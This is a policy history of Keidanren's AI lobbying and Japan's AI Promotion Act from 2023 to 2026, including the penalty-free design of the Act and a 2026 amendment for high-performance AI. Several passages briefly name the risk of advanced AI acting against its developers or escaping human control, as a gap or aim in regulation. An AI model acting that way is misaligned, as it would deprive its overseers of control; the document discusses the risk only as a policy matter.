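Keidanren thought it essential that Japan be able to develop its own AI "without overly relying on the models of other countries". One reason was competition, since a market with one dominant model would leave Japanese companies with little choice. The other was language and culture. Most of the popular models were trained mainly on English, and Keidanren thought this kept them from working as well as they could in Japan.

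Keidanren's first request was for government help in buying GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, which countries and companies were scrambling to get. It also asked for public money for supercomputers and research, a secure supply of components (made in Japan where possible), and a study of domestic alternatives to foreign cloud services. It proposed a large, high-quality Japanese-language database that would draw on public research bodies as well as companies. It considered industrial data the easiest place to start because sharing it raises fewer legal problems than sharing personal data.

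Keidanren asked for a balance between generative AI, basic research and supporting technology, rather than spending everything on catching up with ChatGPT. It saw Japanese advantages in fields such as image recognition. It also suggested adapting Japanese models to the languages and data of countries where Japanese companies do business. All of this was meant to contribute to Trusted Quality AI. For science, Keidanren wanted systems combining AI and robots that could form and test hypotheses on their own.

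A domestic model would only partly solve the problem of dependence. If it ran on American chips in an American company's data centre, Japan would still rely on foreign suppliers, though it would have more control over the model's language, training data and terms of use. Keidanren's requests on chips and cloud services show that it understood this.

### The risks Keidanren left out

Keidanren discussed mostly commercial, legal and social risks. Besides copyright and market power, it mentioned biased data and the danger that people who rely on AI will think less for themselves. It asked schools to decide when children should use AI, and wanted people to learn to check AI output. For workers, it recommended retraining and making it easier to move into growing industries.

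It did not discuss loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems might act against their developers' wishes and that people might be unable to stop them. Nor did it discuss the use of AI to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The diplomats whose work Keidanren was praising did address such risks. Under the G7 code published later that month, developers should consider chemical, biological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

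Keidanren called technological progress irreversible and said that halting the development or use of AI "is not a realistic option". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter, signed by many AI researchers, asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Keidanren did not mention the letter, and its argument does not really apply to such a pause, because laboratories could stop training the largest new models while people kept using the existing ones. The argument is stronger against a halt by Japan alone. Japanese companies did not lead in foundation models, so stopping their work would have done little to slow the companies that did. Keidanren also argued that Japan would have more say over international rules if it became a major user of AI early.

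### The industrial strategy proposal of April 2024

On 16 April 2024 Keidanren published a much broader proposal on reviving Japanese industry. It asked the government for a long-term "Industrial Strategy 2040" to join up its separate plans for energy, chips, start-ups and regions. Keidanren suggested seven strategic fields. The first was "AI and robots", which its 2015 list had also treated as a single item. A summary went to a government forum on domestic investment.

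Keidanren's main argument for AI was now the labour shortage. It wanted Japan to become an "AI and robot superpower" and asked for about three years of concentrated investment, with budgets, tax relief and deregulation used to get the technology into use. It expected AI and robots to replace some workers but thought that skilled craftspeople and essential workers would become more important. It also worried about the balance of payments, because Japan bought so many of its digital services and advanced chips abroad that its payments to foreign companies rose as it digitised.

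Keidanren thought Japanese language models would struggle to make money globally because world demand for Japanese is small, and it recommended building them for specialised uses. It had more hope for image and video generators trained on Japanese content, which it called "AI that can earn". The small demand for Japanese weakens the commercial case for a general Japanese model but does not affect the argument about dependence.

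Electricity had become part of AI policy too. Citing an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' power consumption would double by 2026, Keidanren argued for restarting nuclear plants and building new ones. It also hoped that chips combining light and electronics would cut consumption.

The proposal briefly mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. Keidanren wanted industry, universities and government to develop and deploy AI with AGI in mind. In the passage on ethics and rules, Keidanren added online misinformation to the risks it had covered in 2023 and asked for continued public debate on copyright. The proposal did not cover how people would keep control of an AGI.

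### FUTURE DESIGN 2040

Keidanren presented its next long-term vision, "FUTURE DESIGN 2040", on 9 December 2024. The plan covers social security, energy, regions, innovation, education and labour, and economic diplomacy. The Japan Times (2024) led with a plan to raise GDP to 1 quadrillion yen and a call for higher taxes on the rich. When Tokura introduced the plan to reporters, he spoke of doubling public subsidies for scientific research but did not mention AI.

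In January 2025 he took it to the same investment forum. Keidanren's slides for the meeting project a nominal GDP of 737 trillion yen in fiscal 2030 and 1,006 trillion in fiscal 2040, which implies growth of just over 3% a year. The projection assumes that the government carries out Keidanren's reforms and increases public investment under long-term plans that let companies invest with some confidence about what the state will do.

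Keidanren's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) places AI under "Society 5.0+", its label for creating new value through innovation, one of eight policy areas for the year. AI comes first in its list of growth fields, ahead of robots, semiconductors, space and biotechnology. Keidanren was now using Society 5.0, which in 2016 had been the government's name for a whole future society, with a plus sign added as the name for its own innovation policy.

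Keidanren also used the vision in a proposal for the next Basic Plan, the series of plans in which Society 5.0 had begun. The proposal, which CSTI has on file, built on the goal in FUTURE DESIGN 2040 of making Japan a "science and technology-oriented nation".

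## The AI Promotion Act and its first revisions, 2024–2026

In early 2024 Japan still dealt with AI through guidelines and older laws, while the EU was about to adopt a binding AI law. In July the government set up the AI study group (*AI Seido Kenkyukai*), an expert panel under its AI Strategy Council, to consider whether Japan needed a law too. The group first met on 2 August 2024, jointly with the council. According to the minutes of a later meeting (AI study group, 2024), Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave it four principles: promote innovation while dealing with risks, keep up with rapid change, make Japan's rules compatible with those of other countries, and have the government buy and use AI properly.

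Miho Naganuma, a quality and engineering specialist at NEC, held Keidanren's seat on the group as head of the international strategy working group of its Committee on Digital Economy. Yutaka Matsuo, who had warned in 2018 that Japan might already have lost in AI, chaired the group. Yuko Harayama was also a member, and Hiroaki Kitano, the first head of Keidanren's AI task force, sat on the parent council.

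### Keidanren's voice on the panel

The study group met seven times and heard 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses. At the September meeting, a lawyer from the AI company ABEJA argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, through existing laws and soft law. A manager from Preferred Networks wanted legal rules only where the market failed to weed out unethical AI. He also doubted that foreign developers would give Japan security information even if a law required it. An executive of the delivery company Yamato Transport called excessive regulation a risk. Keidanren held similar views, but the three were speaking for their own companies.

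Naganuma's contribution is harder to trace, because the minutes list who attended without attributing members' comments. The study group's minutes (2024) for 26 December record one comment that industry was watching incident reporting more closely than any other part of the plan, and another that any new duties should be clear and no wider than necessary. Either comment could have come from Naganuma or from the members representing Fujitsu, NTT or the software industry's association. The meeting papers also included a file of members' written submissions, which may record her views more directly.

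The last meeting, on 4 February 2025, provides better evidence. The AI Strategy Council and AI study group's *Joint Meeting Minutes* (2025) include a comment supporting the group's report on behalf of the business community and calling for "AI Powered" companies and an AI-Powered society, which is Keidanren's term. The speaker was very probably Naganuma, because the next comment is about the OECD, where Harayama had worked, and Harayama comes right after Naganuma on the membership list. But she was endorsing a finished text, so the comment does not show that she had changed it.

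### The draft and the consultation

The secretariat presented a draft report on 26 December 2024. It proposed a stronger command centre for AI policy, a national strategy, government guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, and a legal basis for investigating serious incidents. It left medical devices, self-driving vehicles and critical infrastructure to existing laws. One member thought that penalties in a first law would make everyone focus on its detailed wording, and suggested considering the next stage once the system was running.

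The government received 4,557 comments in a public consultation from 27 December to 23 January, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The Cabinet Office's *Results of the Call for Comments* (2025) names all 38 organisations, and Keidanren is not one of them. NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi sent comments, as did the electronics association JEITA and several American technology companies. Keidanren had less need of the consultation because it already had someone on the panel. Its absence means there is no formal Keidanren comment to compare with the changes the government then made.

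Those changes were small. After complaints about deepfakes and copyright, the secretariat added that the guidelines should consider how developers could reduce inappropriate output and be suitably open about their training data. It told the panel that the substance of the report had not changed. The members approved it at the half-hour meeting on 4 February.

The AI Strategy Council and AI study group's *Interim Report* (2025), on which the law was based, put soft law first and recommended legal regulation only where companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. One reason was that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hold back more than necessary. JEITA had questioned this premise in the consultation because foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan.

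The report also has a table that matches risks from AI with the laws that apply to them. The table lists "none" under applicable laws for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence. The panel included this risk, which Keidanren's 2023 strategy had not mentioned, but proposed no specific measure for it.

### What the Act does

The Cabinet sent the AI Promotion Bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it on 28 May. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act.

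The Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and to which every minister belongs. The government must also draw up an AI Basic Plan for research, development and use. One Asia Lawyers' *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), a guide for companies, explains the articles that matter most to business:

- Article 7 tells businesses to try to use AI actively, and obliges them to cooperate with national and local government measures. It covers developers and providers as well as companies that merely use AI in their work.
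- Article 13 requires the state to issue guidelines in keeping with international norms.
- Article 16 requires the state to gather information, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance or advice on the basis of what it finds.

The Act contains no penalties. Suppose a recruitment company's software keeps rejecting qualified applicants because of where they live. The government could study the case and advise the company to correct the software. The company would have a duty to cooperate, but the government could not fine it under the Act for refusing. According to press reports cited by One Asia Lawyers, officials have considered publishing companies' names in some cases. The applicants could still rely on older laws, such as those on employment.

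Diet committees attached resolutions to the Act asking the government not to impose excessive burdens or disclosure requirements on companies during investigations. But they also asked it to consider risk-based regulation if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The Act itself has a review clause.

### The Act beside Keidanren's requests

The law and its first guidelines match much of what Keidanren had asked for in 2023, but the match is uneven:

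| Keidanren's request in 2023 | The Act and related measures | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A single command centre and a comprehensive strategy | Headquarters under the prime minister; AI Basic Plan | Close |
| Room for soft law and voluntary efforts | Non-binding guidelines; no penalties | Close |
| Consistency with international rules | Guidelines must follow international norms | Close |
| Public support for domestic AI | General duties to promote research, shared facilities and skills | Broad; the Act sets no sums |
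| Regulation where AI affects life, rights or the nature of society | No graded duties; existing laws still apply | Partial |
| Clear responsibilities for developers, providers and users | Article 7 puts all three in one category | Weak |
| Action against abuse of market power | Fair competition appears as a principle in the guidelines | Weak |
| Clearer copyright rules and payment to content owners | Left to copyright law; guidelines encourage ways to share profits | Partial |

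Government policy most closely matched Keidanren's proposals on how the government should organize its work on AI and on restraint in regulation, but many others wanted the same things. The match was weaker on the harder questions of who pays and who is liable, on which Keidanren had offered few details. The guidelines do ask companies whose AI has great social influence to work on returning profits to the owners of data and intellectual property. This resembles Keidanren's idea of paying content owners, though creators' groups had also pressed for payment.

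The Japan Association of New Economy, a rival lobby led by Hiroshi Mikitani of the online retailer Rakuten, wanted much the same law. Its *Opinion on the Draft Interim Report* (2025) argued that penalties could discourage innovation, and asked the government to rely on soft law and keep binding law to a minimum. It also said the government needed some power to investigate in order to deal with bad actors. The association was commenting on a draft that already took this approach, so its paper is no better evidence of influence than Keidanren's earlier one, though both show that the law suited organised business.

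The government also had its own reasons for wanting a promotional law. Its AI Strategy Council had published a list of issues in May 2023, five months before Keidanren's second AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Bill* (2025) argued that Japan was falling behind. Japan attracted about $0.7 billion of private investment in AI in 2023, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans. Given these worries, the government would probably have wanted such a law whatever Keidanren said.

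Officials also cited public anxiety. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, which covered about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share of any country. This helps explain why the government wanted a law at all, even though Keidanren had asked it not to rely on legislation alone. It does not explain why the law is so light, since the survey figures would have supported a stricter law at least as well.

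The light design also resembles the mild, early law that Takehiro Ohya recommended in 2018. Keidanren's seat on the panel may have mattered, because it let Keidanren object to anything it disliked. But the minutes contain no record of the panel adding or removing a provision at Keidanren's request.

### The case that the law is too weak

Many of the individuals who answered the consultation wanted penalties. They pointed to sexual deepfakes, threats against artists, and software that copies websites so indiscriminately that it disrupts the sites' business. They doubted that companies would restrain themselves. Others wanted developers to disclose their training data and complained that the panel had not included or heard enough people whose work AI companies used. One commenter warned that without a law like the EU's to protect human rights, Japan would become the Galápagos of the Western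 world. Keidanren had used the same image in 2023 to warn against rules peculiar to Japan.

Some businesses shared part of this concern. SoftBank told the government that foreign companies might weigh the risk of penalties against the profits and decide to operate in grey areas. It wanted the same rules for foreign and domestic companies, so that careful Japanese ones would not lose out. One panel member argued that the state's duty to protect people's lives and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation.

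The government's main reply was that much of this conduct was already illegal. The panel's report cites people in Japan who put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or invented female characters to defraud others. Existing laws on defamation, copyright, malicious software and fraud covered these cases. The panel also thought that writing a duty into law would influence companies, even without a penalty.

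This reply is fairly strong for crimes by people the Japanese police can identify, but weaker for a developer that releases a dangerous model without committing a crime. The minister in charge told the Diet that the Act applied to foreign companies doing business with people in Japan, but the government could not fine those that refused to cooperate. By late 2026 it was preparing to change this for the most capable systems.

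### Keidanren after the Act

Keidanren published its *Fiscal 2025 Activity Plans* on 29 May 2025, the day after the Act passed. The entry for the Committee on Digital Economy, which Naganuma had represented on the panel, does not mention AI. The committee planned to work on systems for sharing industrial data, the review of the personal information law, and international data flows. Three other committees dealt with AI and robots as a growth industry, generative AI and entertainment, and AI and intellectual property.

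Keidanren's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists its main papers from April 2025 to March 2026, and none is about the AI Promotion Act. This suggests that Keidanren did not see the law as needing further work, though the entries are only a few lines long. Keidanren may have responded to the law in other ways, such as in meetings or at a press conference.

Keidanren continued its work on data, setting up a joint council with the government's Digital Agency in June 2025 to help companies share industrial data.

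The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its four aims were to use AI, create it, make it more trustworthy, and change society so that people can work with it. The first three correspond roughly to Keidanren's 2023 strategy, which had called for active use, better handling of risks and stronger domestic development. An outline in the Cabinet Office's *State of Deliberations in the AI Strategy Expert Panel* (2025) described "trustworthy AI" as a Japanese strength to sell abroad. This resembles Keidanren's Trusted Quality AI, but the G7 and the EU had long used similar language. Naganuma sat on the new expert panel too, this time listed only as an employee of NEC.

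### A request on legal services

Keidanren's clearest request about AI in this period was to loosen Article 72 of the Attorneys Act, which forbids anyone but a lawyer to handle legal business for pay. In August 2023 the Justice Ministry had warned that an AI service might break this rule if it rewrote contracts to suit a particular dispute or negotiation. Companies could buy software that flagged departures from a standard contract, but their staff had to make the changes.

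Keidanren included the issue in its annual list of regulatory requests in September 2025. It presented the details on 9 January 2026 in *Promoting Legal Tech Services That Use Generative AI* (2026), slides on file at the Cabinet Office. Keidanren wanted companies to be able to buy services that correct contracts automatically, with an employee making the final check. In return, it suggested requiring companies to have a proper system for judging the output, or requiring lawyers to supervise the services' development.

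One example in the slides is an unnamed company whose 20 legal staff spend 8,000 hours a year reviewing 4,000 contracts. Keidanren estimated that AI would halve that time, saving 4,000 hours, which is the work of two employees or a tenth of the department's working time. Keidanren then applied the 10% to about 50,000 corporate legal staff across Japan, in what it called a bold estimate. An estimate for one company is weak evidence for a national figure, especially as companies differ in how many routine contracts they handle.

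Keidanren's better argument was that people were already asking general chatbots for legal help, and these could give convincing but wrong answers. Restricting specialised services might therefore push companies towards less reliable ones. The Japan Association of New Economy had made a similar point a year earlier about advice on insurance, health and law. In October 2026 a new government council on AI and digital reform took up the relationship between AI and the licensed professions, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Keidanren was one of the lobbies that had helped to raise the issue.

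Meanwhile, Keidanren treated AI mainly as a field for investment. In its 2026 annual report, it called for more public and private investment in strategic industries, including AI, semiconductors and robots. In March 2026 it issued a separate proposal on robots under the label "AI+".

### From advice to orders

The Cabinet adopted a second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. The government had decided to revise the plan every year for the time being. The new plan responds to the spread of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and calls for organisations to redesign their work and decisions around AI. It also commits the government to quicker investigations under Article 16 and a continuous review of AI rules, including the Act. Officials are to keep studying who should be liable for harm from AI, a question on which Keidanren had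 asked for clarity in 2023.

Use of generative AI was still uneven when the expert panel met on 26 October 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Panel Presents 2030 Vision* (2026) gives adoption rates of 8.9% in health and care and 12.4% in logistics and transport. But the government was also turning to the risks of the most capable models, and a working group began discussing how to amend the Act.

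On 11 November the working group considered a draft that would require companies to take safety measures for AI above a certain performance level. The state could demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Review of the AI Act* (2026). The outline that followed on 18 November concerned high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that it covered foreign companies and limited penalties to companies that failed to report or defied an order.

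By the end of the month the government had settled the main points of an amendment, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese portal Sina (2026). The amendment would require companies that develop or operate high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious accidents. One purpose is to guard against AI escaping human control. Less than two years earlier, the study group had found no law that applied to this risk.

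The amendment would leave most of the Act unchanged, including its reliance on guidelines for ordinary uses of AI. Keidanren's earlier papers contain arguments for and against the new duties. In 2023 it accepted regulation where AI affects human life, and it has consistently wanted Japan's rules to fit with those abroad. But in 2021 it complained that the EU was putting too much responsibility on providers, and it has regularly asked for precise definitions. Which companies the duties affect will depend largely on where the government sets the performance threshold. A high threshold would mainly affect the foreign developers of the most capable models, while a lower one could also cover Japanese companies that build their own.
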